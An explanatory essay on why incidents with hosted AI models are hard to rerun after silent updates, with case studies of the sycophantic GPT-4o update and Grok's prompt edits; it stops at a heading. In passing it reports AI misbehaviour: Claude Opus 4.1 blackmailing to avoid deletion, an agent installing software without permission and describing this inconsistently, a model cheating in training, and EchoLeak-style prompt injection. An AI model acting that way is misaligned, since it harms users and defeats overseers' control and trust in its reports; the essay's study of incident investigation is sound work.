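# Silent model updates and version drift: why incidents with deployed AI are hard to rerun

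## Hosted models, their versions, and what it means to rerun an incident

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are hosted models. They run on their providers' servers, and people reach them through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The provider can therefore change a model at any time, and does not always announce it. This mostly causes trouble after something goes wrong. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice or an automated assistant leaks private data, investigators would like to rerun the situation on the same system with one detail altered, to learn what the behaviour depended on. By then, the provider may have updated or withdrawn the system. Explaining what changed is complicated because "the model" a user talks to is several things working together.

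### From a message to an answer

When someone types a question into a chat app, software on the provider's servers combines it with the earlier turns of the conversation, any uploaded files or search results, and a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the provider, or a developer building on the provider's API, places before the user's text. A router may then choose which of several models handles the request. Filters, often smaller models trained to recognise forbidden content, may check the assembled text and block it.

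Text that passes the filters goes to the model itself. The model uses its weights, the numbers produced by training, to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Sampling settings control how the software picks a token from those probabilities. The best-known setting is temperature. At a low temperature, the software picks the most likely token nearly every time, while at a high temperature it picks unlikely tokens more often. The software adds the token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. More filters may check the answer before the user sees it.

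A hosted model's behaviour can change even when its weights stay the same. In January 2026, OpenAI used a new system prompt to make GPT-5.2 Instant's default personality more conversational, according to its *Model Release Notes*. Routing, which determines which model answers, can matter even more. In autumn 2025, OpenAI was sending parts of conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model from the one the user had selected. In 2026, a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, replaced GPT-5.4 Thinking when paying users reached a usage limit. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can still switch models automatically for safety. So in the conversations most likely to end in harm, the answer may not have come from the model the user selected.

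Developers once set the sampling temperature themselves and could record it. For GPT-6 Astra, a flagship model of 2026, OpenAI instructs developers in its guide *Using GPT-6* to remove temperature and a related setting from their requests. The provider now sets these values, and developers' own logs will not contain them.

The serving stack is the software and hardware that run the weights, including routing, sampling settings and filters. The deployed configuration is everything on the provider's side that shaped an answer, namely the weights, system prompt and serving stack. Some providers also run monitors that review conversations afterwards. These fall outside the deployed configuration because they do not shape the answer, but their records may help an investigator.

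### Snapshots, aliases and the ways a version can change

A snapshot is a fixed, identifiable copy of a model's weights, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, whose name includes its date. An alias is a name that the provider can point to a different snapshot. Google points its alias `gemini-flash-latest` to a new model with every release, after two weeks' notice by email.

The form of a model name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. Anthropic has used names of the same form for both. Its *Model IDs and versioning* describes `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that version, but `claude-sonnet-4-6` as a snapshot whose weights the company promises not to change. OpenAI's catalogue is harder to read. Its *GPT-6 Astra* entry lists only one snapshot, which has the same undated name as the model. Its *Chat Latest* entry lists `chat-latest` among snapshots and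 aliases, under a sentence about locking in a specific version, but also warns that the underlying snapshot "will be regularly updated". An investigator who finds only a model name in a log therefore has to look up what the provider meant by it at the time.

A silent update is a change to the deployed configuration that the provider does not announce to users when it happens. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened how long GPT-5.2 Thinking reasoned before answering at two of the settings available to ChatGPT users. The same update mistakenly shortened it at a third setting, Extended. The company's release notes have no entry for that day, but the change appears in the entry for 4 February, when OpenAI restored the Extended setting. For more than three weeks, users who chose Extended got less reasoning time than before, under the same name.

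Drift is a change over time in the measured behaviour of a model offered under the same name or product. For example, a developer who puts the same hundred test questions to one snapshot every week has measured drift if the scores move by more than chance would explain. A silent update happens on the provider's side and may not cause drift that outsiders can observe. Drift can also follow an update that the provider announced. It can occur even when a developer pins a snapshot. Anthropic warns that changes to its router, safety classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour while the model ID and weights stay the same.

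A rollback replaces a new version with an earlier one. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a snapshot of its o4-mini model less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content. In a better-known case, OpenAI rolled back the April 2025 update to GPT-4o because it made the model sycophantic. Providers roll back a version because it misbehaved, so the version investigators most need to study may have been in use for only a few days.

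Retirement is the end of access to a model. A provider can retire a model from one product but not another. In February 2026, for example, OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT but left the API unchanged. The provider may or may not keep the weights afterwards. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a list of past and upcoming retirements, lists a shutdown date of 11 December 2026 for the snapshot `gpt-5-2025-08-07`, sixteen months after the date in its name.

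### The app and the API

How much of this a user can see or control depends on how they access the model. In a consumer app, the user picks at most a product name or a level. ChatGPT offers levels such as Instant, Medium and High, and the model behind a level depends on the user's plan. While a new version is rolling out, two people who make the same choice may also reach different models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes a recent rollout of this kind, of GPT-6.2 for Instant and Thinking.

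A saved conversation does not preserve the model that produced it. When OpenAI retired GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on its successors. If someone reopened a troubling GPT-5.1 conversation that April to show an investigator how the chatbot talked, any new replies would have come from a different model.

An API makes model versions easier for developers to track. They can name a snapshot in each request, log the name, and normally expect some warning before the snapshot is retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models but may give only two weeks for previews, and it reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. Developers lose part of this advantage when they use an alias. Willison (2025), who writes about building software on language models, called the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`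 risky for developers because it tended to change without warning.

Rerunning an app incident through the API may not reproduce the original conditions, even with the same model snapshot. The snapshot fixes the weights, but the API request may lack the app's system prompt and may not pass through the same router and filters.

### What counts as an incident, and what a transcript leaves out

A widely used definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts it as a starting point. It defines an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation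 of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm, but has not, an AI hazard. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, instead counts near misses as incidents. This difference matters little for rerunning an incident, because a near miss raises the same questions about cause.

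The usual evidence of an incident is a transcript or, for an agent (an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser or an email account), a log of what it read and did. A transcript can show that a behaviour happened but not how often it would happen, because software picks each token partly by chance and the same input can lead to different answers. The transcripts that reach investigators are also not a fair sample. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur about ten times in a million, and each of those ten transcripts will look as damning as one from a system that misbehaves every time.

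The other gap is not knowing what the behaviour depended on. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant an email with hidden instructions could cause it to give away confidential data. They could not settle from the public record whether Copilot had failed to tell the hidden commands from the user's own requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. These faults probably need different repairs. The model's written reasoning may help, where a provider keeps it, but the same paper cautions that such reasoning does not always reflect the process that produced the action. Better evidence would come from running the case again many times with the same email, plus a plain label marking the hidden text as coming from an outsider. Confusion about the source would be a good explanation if the leaks became rare,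 and a poor one if they continued at the same rate.

### The counterfactual rerun

That experiment is a counterfactual rerun, which means running an incident's context again many times, with one element changed, on the configuration that produced the incident. Let *c* be the context, meaning everything specific to the case that went into the model: the user's messages, earlier turns, files, web pages, and tool results. Let *s* be the deployed configuration, including the system prompt, whether the provider or a developer wrote it. Then *p*(*c*, *s*) is the probability of the behaviour in context *c* on configuration *s*. The behaviour must be something one can check for in every output by the same rule, such as "the assistant sent the file to an outside address".

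Nobody can read *p*(*c*, *s*) off a transcript, but anyone who can run the system can estimate it. If the behaviour appears in *k* of *n* runs, the estimate is *k*/*n*. Now change one element of the context, say by deleting the hidden instruction, and call the result *c*′. The effect of that element is the difference

*p*(*c*, *s*) − *p*(*c*′, *s*).

An investigator with enough access can also change one part of *s*, such as a sentence in the system prompt, hold the context and the rest of the configuration fixed, and measure the difference in *p*(*c*, *s*). A large difference means that the behaviour depended on the part that was changed. If the difference stays near zero across many such changes, and *p*(*c*, *s*) is itself high, the behaviour looks more like a stable tendency of the system.

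Exact replay, by contrast, aims to reproduce the original output token for token. This can help to authenticate a transcript, or let specialists examine the model's internal calculations at the moment things went wrong. It is demanding because it requires the weights, the full input and details such as the random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. Exact replay is no use for estimating a rate, because a perfect replay returns the same answer every time and so adds no information about *p*(*c*, *s*) beyond what the transcript contained. A counterfactual rerun needs new random choices on every run, so it does not require the original seed. Providers can fairly object that exact replay of a hosted model is often impractical, but that objection does not apply to the counterfactual rerun.

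### Three conditions

A counterfactual rerun needs the original configuration, the original context, and enough repetitions.

Investigators need the original configuration because both sides of the subtraction have to use the *s* of the incident. Ezell and colleagues therefore want incident reports to state the exact model and system version, and want developers to be ready, in severe cases, to give investigators access to that version in the same runtime environment. A test on today's version under the same name will also run, but it will measure *p*(*c*, *s*′) for some other configuration *s*′.

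The original context can be harder to recover than it seems. For a short chat, it may be a page of text that the user can copy. For an agent, it includes every web page and tool result that the model received, as well as the state of the tools, such as the contents of a shopping cart. These records are often incomplete or short-lived. Ezell and colleagues reported that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default. The company that deployed the system may not have the missing records either, because deployers cannot always monitor the context that users supply, as Sidhu and colleagues note.

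An investigator needs more repetitions than most people would guess. OpenAI has used a test that counts a question as solved only if the model answers it correctly in all four of four attempts. A model that is right 90% of the time on each independent attempt passes such a test on only about 66% of questions, since 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66. Rare behaviour requires many more runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so if its probability is 1%, an investigator needs 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Comparing two conditions can also take many runs. If the behaviour appears in 30 of 100 runs with the original context and in 20 of 100 with the altered one, the gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error and could plausibly be due to chance. The same proportions in 1,000 runs each would leave little doubt that the difference is real. A thousand runs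 of a chatbot take some money and an afternoon, but with an agent, somebody also has to restore the inbox, the files and the shopping cart before each run.

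## What a rerun on a different version can and cannot show

By the time investigators have recovered the context and found the money for a thousand runs, the provider may have patched the system. They can still send an altered context to the version now available under the same name and measure how often the behaviour appears, but it is less clear what they can learn about the incident from that rate.

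Write *s*₀ for the deployed configuration that produced the incident and *s*₁ for a later one. The case against relying on the later one goes like this:

- The question concerns the system that failed, so investigators need both *p*(*c*, *s*₀) and *p*(*c*′, *s*₀).
- A rerun on a later system measures the later system, so it gives them *p*(*c*′, *s*₁).
- The two systems may differ in ways that affect the behaviour. After an incident, the provider has often tried to make sure that they do.
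- A changed result may therefore come from the altered prompt or from the altered system, and the result alone cannot separate them.

A regulator deciding whether a chatbot can stay on the market needs to know how today's version behaves, rather than the one that failed, and should test today's version. The argument applies when someone uses a result from *s*₁ to explain what happened on *s*₀.

### A prompt effect and a version effect

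The total change between the incident and the rerun is the sum of two differences:

*p*(*c*′, *s*₁) − *p*(*c*, *s*₀) = [*p*(*c*′, *s*₀) − *p*(*c*, *s*₀)] + [*p*(*c*′, *s*₁) − *p*(*c*′, *s*₀)]

The first bracket is the prompt effect, which a counterfactual rerun is supposed to measure. The second is the version effect, the change from moving the altered prompt to the new system. Both contain *p*(*c*′, *s*₀), the rate for the altered prompt on the original system, which nobody can measure once that system is gone.

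Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot gave out dangerous doses in 30% of runs when the user claimed to be a nurse. An investigator deletes the claim, runs the prompt on the patched version and gets 2%. The total change is −0.28, but how much of it came from deleting the claim depends on how often the edited prompt would have produced the behaviour on the old version, which was not measured. If that rate was 28%, the prompt effect is 0.28 − 0.30 = −0.02 and the version effect is 0.02 − 0.28 = −0.26, so the patch explains almost all of the change. If it was 3%, the prompt effect is −0.27 and the version effect is −0.01, so deleting the claim explains almost all of it. The investigator would see 30% and 2% in both cases, and in the first could wrongly blame the claim for nearly all the dangerous answers.

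Changing the prompt or the model version can have a large effect on behaviour. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an AI Alignment Forum post about investigating why models misbehave, describes an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.1 faced deletion and could blackmail someone to avoid it. Removing one instruction, which told the model to consider what its situation implied for its own goals, cut the blackmail rate from 86% to 18%. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similarly large difference between two tests of one OpenAI alias, made about two months apart. The earlier test found roughly ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour, and the later one found about the reverse.

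The invented example also assumed that the investigator knew the original rate. An incident usually supplies only one transcript, which people noticed because it went wrong. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) shows how this kind of selection can distort a comparison between models. The researchers collected chats from 18 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots, and chose passages in which the chatbot had behaved badly. They then gave models each conversation up to a given user message, had them write the next reply, and used an AI judge to score it. Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a user's false belief, scored 86.2% in the original replies and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, scored 50.3% when it answered again. About half of the 70.6-point fall therefore appeared without any change in the model's name, so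 the newer model should not be credited with all of it.

Moore and colleagues expected such a gap because they had selected harmful conversations. They also suggest that the original chats may have involved system prompts, memory of earlier conversations or model snapshots that their test lacked. Their data cannot show how much each contributed.

### Running both prompts on the new version

An investigator can remove the confounding by running both the original and the altered prompt on the new version and computing *p*(*c*′, *s*₁) − *p*(*c*, *s*₁), which holds the version constant. Ku and Siddiqui (2026), in *Verification-Time Dependency on a Disappearing Evaluator*, recommend a paired design like this, with both prompts sent to the same system under the same declared conditions in each block of the test. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a thorough form of this comparison.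 An AI investigator edits a prompt, draws a fresh batch of 30 responses at the original sampling settings, and reports the change from the baseline rate. It runs about 10 to 15 such experiments per behaviour, to rule out rival explanations as well as confirm the one it favours.

Rerunning a prompt with one detail removed is a good way to study how that detail affects the version that answers. If that version is the updated one, *s*₁, the result carries over to the original, *s*₀, only if the update didn't change the model's sensitivity to that detail. Patches aimed at the behaviour are especially likely to change it, because the more they reduce the behaviour's rate, the less an edit can lower it further. If the original prompt now produces the behaviour in 2% of runs, removing a detail can lower the rate by at most two points, even if the same edit would have lowered it by 25 points on the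 old version.

The blackmail experiment could run into this problem. Anthropic has reported that later Claude models do substantially better on its original blackmail tests. If one of those models rarely blackmails anyone, with or without the instruction about its own goals, a paired test on it will show little effect from the instruction, even though the instruction accounted for 68 points on Opus 4.1.

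Comparing ratios may help. Suppose a patch cuts both rates tenfold, from 30% and 5% to 3% and 0.5%. The original prompt is still six times as likely to cause the behaviour, and an investigator with enough runs could detect this. But nobody outside the company would know that the patch had reduced both rates by the same factor. It may instead have blocked the one phrase that made the original prompt dangerous, in which case the two rates would now be about the same.

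### Four outcomes

Suppose the investigator changes one detail of the context and reruns it many times, on either the original version or a later one. The behaviour may or may not recur.

If the behaviour recurs at about the original rate on the same version, this is evidence of a stable tendency, as in any counterfactual rerun. However, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that a detail can appear irrelevant when removed alone and still matter when removed together with another. For instance, two sentences in an email might each be enough to trigger a leak, so deleting only one would not prevent it.

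If editing a detail makes the behaviour disappear on the same version, the behaviour depended on that detail, provided that the edit changed nothing else important. This is hard to ensure, because deleting a sentence may also change the prompt's tone or make it look more like a test. An investigator who tries enough edits will also probably find one that makes the behaviour disappear. Ku and Siddiqui therefore want investigators to choose the edit, the rule for classifying outputs and the analysis before they look at any results. Even a well-established dependence on one detail is not always reassuring, because a detail such as a user mentioning that they are a nurse will appear in a great many conversations.

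Recurrence on a later version is real evidence of a stable tendency, since the behaviour has survived both the edit and whatever the provider changed. Failure to recur there is much weaker evidence of a one-off. To illustrate with more invented numbers, suppose the investigator initially thinks a stable tendency and a one-off are equally likely. If there was a stable tendency, it has a 20% chance of surviving the patch and showing up in the rerun. If the incident was a one-off, there is a 1% chance that the later version shows the behaviour anyway. Seeing the behaviour then raises the probability of a stable tendency from 50% to about 95%, because 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) ≈ 0.95. Not seeing it lowers the probability only to about 45%, because 0.80/(0.80 + 0.99) ≈ 0.45. The drop is small because the behaviour would probably be absent from the rerun whether or not there had been a stable tendency.

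The numbers would be different after an update unrelated to the behaviour. If a stable tendency had a 90% chance of surviving the update and a rerun did not reproduce the behaviour, the probability that the original version had the tendency would fall to about 9%. So how much a negative result on a later version shows depends on what changed in between, which outsiders often do not know.

If the behaviour recurs on a new version after a detail was altered, that detail may still have mattered, because the update can cancel the effect of the edit. The edit might have cut the rate from 30% to 5% on the old version, and an unrelated update might have raised it back to 30%. Recurrence also doesn't prove that the behaviour persisted, since the update may have introduced it afresh. If models from several companies all behave the same way in this context, the context probably deserves more attention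 than the history of one model.

Another reason to distrust a clean result from a later version is that a tendency can remain without appearing in the test. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained a small open-weight model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With step-by-step reasoning on, the model's answers looked no worse than those of a copy trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share grew. If a provider gave a model more time to reason after an incident, a behaviour might disappear from the default setting but remain at faster settings.

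Kaplan also cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who studied a model that had learned to cheat during training and had become misaligned more broadly. Further safety training on chat-style prompts made it look well behaved in chat tests, but it remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. Researchers had deliberately made the models in both experiments worse, so the results show that a patch can leave part of a problem in place, but not how often ordinary patches do. Anthropic's experience with blackmail gives some reason to take the possibility seriously in deployed models too, because its researchers still found concerning behaviour in newly written scenarios after results on the original tests had improved.

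### Substitutes for the lost version

Most objections to the argument amount to proposals for estimating *p*(*c*′, *s*₀) without the original system. Some of them work in the right conditions.

#### Persistence within a model family

A later model from the same provider may be close enough to the original for a rerun to be informative, since providers build successive models with similar data and methods. Some evidence supports this. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) measured how often models reached correct answers to science questions through shortcuts, and found that GPT and Gemini models continued to do so across several releases, though at falling rates. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, found that how a model holds a position under pressure depends on the company that built it, but whether it holds the position at all depends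 on its generation.

Broader comparisons suggest that models from the same family resemble each other only modestly more than models from different families. *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models* (2026) found that 21 of 32 models were closest to another model from their own family by average distance between answers, but only 14 were by another measure. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) found that pairs of agents from the same family scored only 5.9 percentage points higher for similarity in tool use than pairs from different families.

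Ku and Siddiqui reanalysed the answers of models that had each approved or declined the same 50 cases. They compared one model with the replacement that its host, Groq, recommended when retiring it. The replacement, which came from a different family, made the opposite decision in 19 of the 50 cases (38%). The two models had run with different reasoning settings and output limits, which may explain part of the difference. Ordinary variation between runs cannot account for the difference, because repeated runs of a single model almost always gave the same decision.

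A later model can substitute for one that is no longer available only if it still behaves in the way that caused the incident. Similarity on average is not enough, because a provider may leave most of a model's behaviour unchanged for years but has the most reason to remove behaviour that caused an incident.

#### Bracketing

Testing the versions from before and after an incident can show the range in which a lost version's behaviour fell only if behaviour moves in one direction from version to version, and often it does not. In the *DelusionEval* tests, the rate of delusional behaviour was 32.3% for GPT-4 Turbo, about 50% for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. Had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 both disappeared, an investigator relying on the other two would have underestimated their rate at between 16% and 32%. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Claude Opus took fewer shortcuts with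 each release up to 4.7 and then more at 4.8, so an investigator who had lost 4.7 would have overestimated its rate. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found a similar reversal in a harmless trait, with Claude models' one-word answers becoming more conventional for several generations and then less so.

Bracketing is least reliable after a rollback. If the provider restored the version that was in use before the incident, the "before" and "after" tests run on the same system. Their results will agree, but that agreement is not evidence of how the version in between behaved.

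#### Logs and reasoning traces

A complete, unaltered log can settle some questions without a rerun, such as whether a hidden instruction reached the model, which tool the agent called, or whether a filter fired. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that manipulated context may exist only briefly while an agent is running, and that a compromised agent may tamper with its own logs. They add that an incident can arise from interactions between components that each worked as intended, in which case a log of the model alone would miss the cause.

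A log does not show what would have happened with a different input. People who want to know that usually start with the model's written reasoning, which may give a reason for the action. This is a sensible start. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates why models misbehave in six simulated settings, takes its hypotheses from the written reasoning, then tests them by changing the environment and running the model again. *Thought Branches* (2025) illustrates why the testing is needed. It studied models that resorted to blackmail and whose reasoning included sentences about self-preservation. A reader would probably have taken self-preservation for the motive, but resampling the text that followed those sentences showed that they had little effect on whether blackmail occurred.

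Asking the model about an incident afterwards is no better than rerunning it. The agent in *Ambient Persuasion in a Deployed AI Agent* (2026) installed software without permission, and later described this as incomplete execution in one account and a policy violation in another, depending on how people asked.

A skilled reader might be able to predict the result of an edit from the transcript. Anthropic tested AI predictors on this task by giving them a transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour. Predictors with tools for reading the model's internal activity did no better than one that saw only the transcript. Special training improved predictors substantially, even in settings left out of that training. This is the most promising of the log-based substitutes for a rerun, but its training data came from reruns. To trust such a predictor on a lost version, one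 would want evidence that it had predicted that version's behaviour correctly while the version could still be run.

A provider's logs may also contain thousands of similar conversations from the original configuration, some with the suspect detail and some without it. Comparing them could give a rough estimate of the prompt effect, but only if the two groups of users were otherwise alike, and people who say they are nurses probably ask different questions from people who do not.

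Ku and Siddiqui suggest running counterfactual tests before a system disappears and keeping the raw responses. This works for questions somebody thought to ask in time. They argue that if a new question comes up in a dispute two years later, the honest course is to say the evidence is unavailable rather than quietly test a replacement.

#### The provider's own rerun

The provider may still have the weights, the system prompt and the full logs, and its staff know the system best. Where this objection applies, it is the strongest one, because the company can measure *p*(*c*′, *s*₀) directly. Internal investigations have also produced useful explanations. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 looked deceptive when it invented search results after researchers fed it fake defamatory material about Anthropic. Anthropic later found that the model had taken the material for a prompt injection (an attempt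 to plant instructions in what it reads), which it had been trained to ignore.

An internal rerun can settle a dispute only if the company kept the whole configuration, including the router and filters, and used it for the test. A company can easily get this wrong even with the right weights. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the ChatGPT app, although OpenAI offered the API alias as a way to evaluate the app's model. Outsiders also need to see enough of the method and results to check them. Ezell and colleagues note that developers may not use the best methods of causal analysis and have poor incentives to share some of what they find. A company facing a lawsuit has an interest in the answer, so its unpublished rerun will persuade few people who did not already trust it.

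### "We cannot reproduce it"

A provider can be sincere and still mislead people about an incident. Suppose a company receives a troubling transcript on Monday, adds a line to the system prompt on Tuesday, and asks its safety team to investigate on Wednesday. The team runs the conversation 500 times on the live system and never sees the behaviour. It reports that it cannot reproduce the problem, which is true of the changed system it tested. Journalists and users will take the company to mean that the original answer was a fluke, or perhaps that someone faked the transcript.

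If the old version had misbehaved in 30% of runs, 500 clean runs on it would have been almost impossible, so the same test on Monday's system would have been very informative. The test on Wednesday's system indicates only that the rate is now probably below about 0.6%. Nobody on the team needs to have hidden anything, since they may not even know about Tuesday's change, particularly if another group made it and the model's name stayed the same.

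A patch shows that the company thought a change was worth making. Critics can make the opposite mistake and treat it as an admission. It does not show that the behaviour was common, because a company whose service handles a billion conversations a week has reason to fix something that happens once in a million. The company may also have acted as a precaution before it understood the case, or may have already scheduled the update.

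Even if the measured rate of the behaviour on the original prompt fell from 30% to 2% after the patch, that would show only that something in the update affected the behaviour. It would not identify which part, and updates often bundle several changes. OpenAI's own explanation for the sycophantic GPT-4o update was tentative. It said changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination.

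The company could avoid much of this by reporting what it ran. A useful report would include the number of runs, how many showed the behaviour, the version tested, and every known difference from the version that produced the incident. It would also disclose whether the company no longer had the original version or had not tried it. Ku and Siddiqui propose calling a test "inconclusive" when it cannot separate an effect from ordinary variation, and insist that such a result is not evidence of no effect. A rerun on a patched system in which the behaviour does not appear would likewise be inconclusive about what went wrong on the old one.

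## How deployed models change without notice: the recorded cases

Outsiders rarely get a full list of what changed between an incident and a rerun. The best evidence comes from a few cases in which a change went badly enough that the provider explained it publicly. These cases involve new weights, edited system prompts, faults in the serving stack, and routing. Routing is part of the serving stack, but it raises its own problems because it can switch a conversation to different weights partway through.

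The recorded cases are a skewed sample. Companies mostly publish explanations after users have complained, so changes that nobody noticed are missing. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues mention several changes that would be easy to miss. A provider may install new inference software or retrain a model to resist a newly discovered jailbreak (a prompt that gets around its safety training). They suggest that some providers might also quietly switch to a quantised copy of the weights, which stores the numbers less precisely and costs less to run.

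### New weights: GPT-4o in April 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Within a year it had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness under the same name, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's release notes list six dated updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, but do not indicate which the company considered major. Some entries contain almost no information. In August 2024, OpenAI wrote that users tended to prefer the new version, but that the company could not yet describe exactly how the responses differed.

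The April 2025 update changed the weights through further training. In the last stage of this training, reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's responses to prompts, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI had prepared separate changes to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and combined them in one model. The update also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

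OpenAI's tests missed the problem. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model before launch seemed to like it, but no evaluation in the launch process specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI trusted the favorable test results and launched it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday, it had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults.

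| Period in 2025 | Weights behind "GPT-4o" in ChatGPT | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Earlier version | Before the patch |
| 24–25 April | Earlier or updated, as the rollout proceeded | Before the patch |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | Updated version | Before the patch |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | Updated version | Patched |
| 28–29 April | Updated or earlier, as the rollback proceeded | Unclear |
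| After the rollback | Earlier version | Unclear |

Someone who used ChatGPT every day that week could therefore have encountered at least three configurations under one product name, and a fourth if OpenAI left the patched prompt in place after restoring the old weights. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, describes the prompt change as a temporary fix, but OpenAI's account does not give a date for its removal.

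The date on a transcript may not be enough to identify the configuration that produced it. A conversation from Monday 28 April could have come before or after the rollback reached the user. OpenAI also gave no hour or time zone for the Sunday patch. If the patch went out late on Sunday in California, it was already Monday morning in London, so a British user's Monday transcript might predate it.

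The update was only partly silent. OpenAI's release note of 25 April covered memory and problem-solving and also mentioned "subtle changes to the way it responds". A user who read it would have known that the model had changed, but would have had no reason to expect flattery. OpenAI later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update, because it expected the effect to be subtle, and that the notes contained too little detail. It promised to communicate better.

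Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, quotes a well-known reply in which ChatGPT called a plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius". The user had posted the prompt on Reddit, so at least part of the context survived, but by 5 May anyone who pasted it into ChatGPT would have reached the earlier weights. The API offered no obvious way to reach the updated ones. OpenAI had released its March update both in ChatGPT and through the alias `chatgpt-4o-latest`, but its note for 25 April mentioned no API version.

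A test on the earlier weights would still have been useful. If the earlier model had produced equally warm praise for the business plan, the April update would have been a poor explanation for the reply. But without the April weights, no one could directly test how much the user's wording had contributed. The Reddit prompt may also have been only part of the context. OpenAI found that saved memories made the sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

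Outsiders could not reconstruct the Sunday patch with confidence either. Willison suspected that OpenAI had removed an instruction to match the user's "vibe", but the company had not confirmed this. Testing whether a prompt change alone could have fixed the model would have required both the withdrawn weights and the wording of the patch.

### Edited system prompts: Grok in 2025

One version of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and it continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

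xAI explained the incident the following night. In the statement that Gizmodo quotes, the company said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the X bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM PST. The new instruction had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that, by xAI's account, the change had bypassed the company's usual code review for prompts. xAI reversed it and promised additional checks.

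This account is more precise than those most providers give, but it leaves gaps. xAI described what the instruction did without quoting it. The time is also slightly uncertain because xAI gave it in "PST", although California uses daylight time in May. Read literally, "PST" would put the change an hour later on local clocks, which could matter to someone sorting Grok's posts into those made before and after the edit.

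In a second controversy that month, Grok questioned the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had not clarified whether this was connected to the edit of 14 May. Rerunning Grok with and without the unauthorised instruction would have been a good way to find out, but only someone who had the edited prompt could have done it.

Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which X users encountered a modified Grok prompt. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. It had already blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an incident in February. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok began using that name in July and that xAI removed a directive from its prompt on 8 July. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told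 NPR that the changes to Grok appeared to have encouraged it to reproduce toxic content.

System prompts should be the easiest part of a configuration to recover because they are short texts. xAI began posting Grok's prompts on GitHub after the May incident. If the published July prompt matched the one in use, and xAI still offered the same snapshot through its API, an outsider could have restored the deleted directive a week later and compared the two versions. They would also have needed the posts that the bot had read on X.

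An investigator of the May incident would have had to guess the instruction's wording. If they added their own instruction about South Africa to the published prompt and got answers about "white genocide" to unrelated questions, that would make xAI's explanation more plausible by showing that a single line can have this effect. It would be weak evidence of how often xAI's own line had produced the behaviour, since small differences in wording can change the rate.

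### Faults in the serving stack: Claude in 2025

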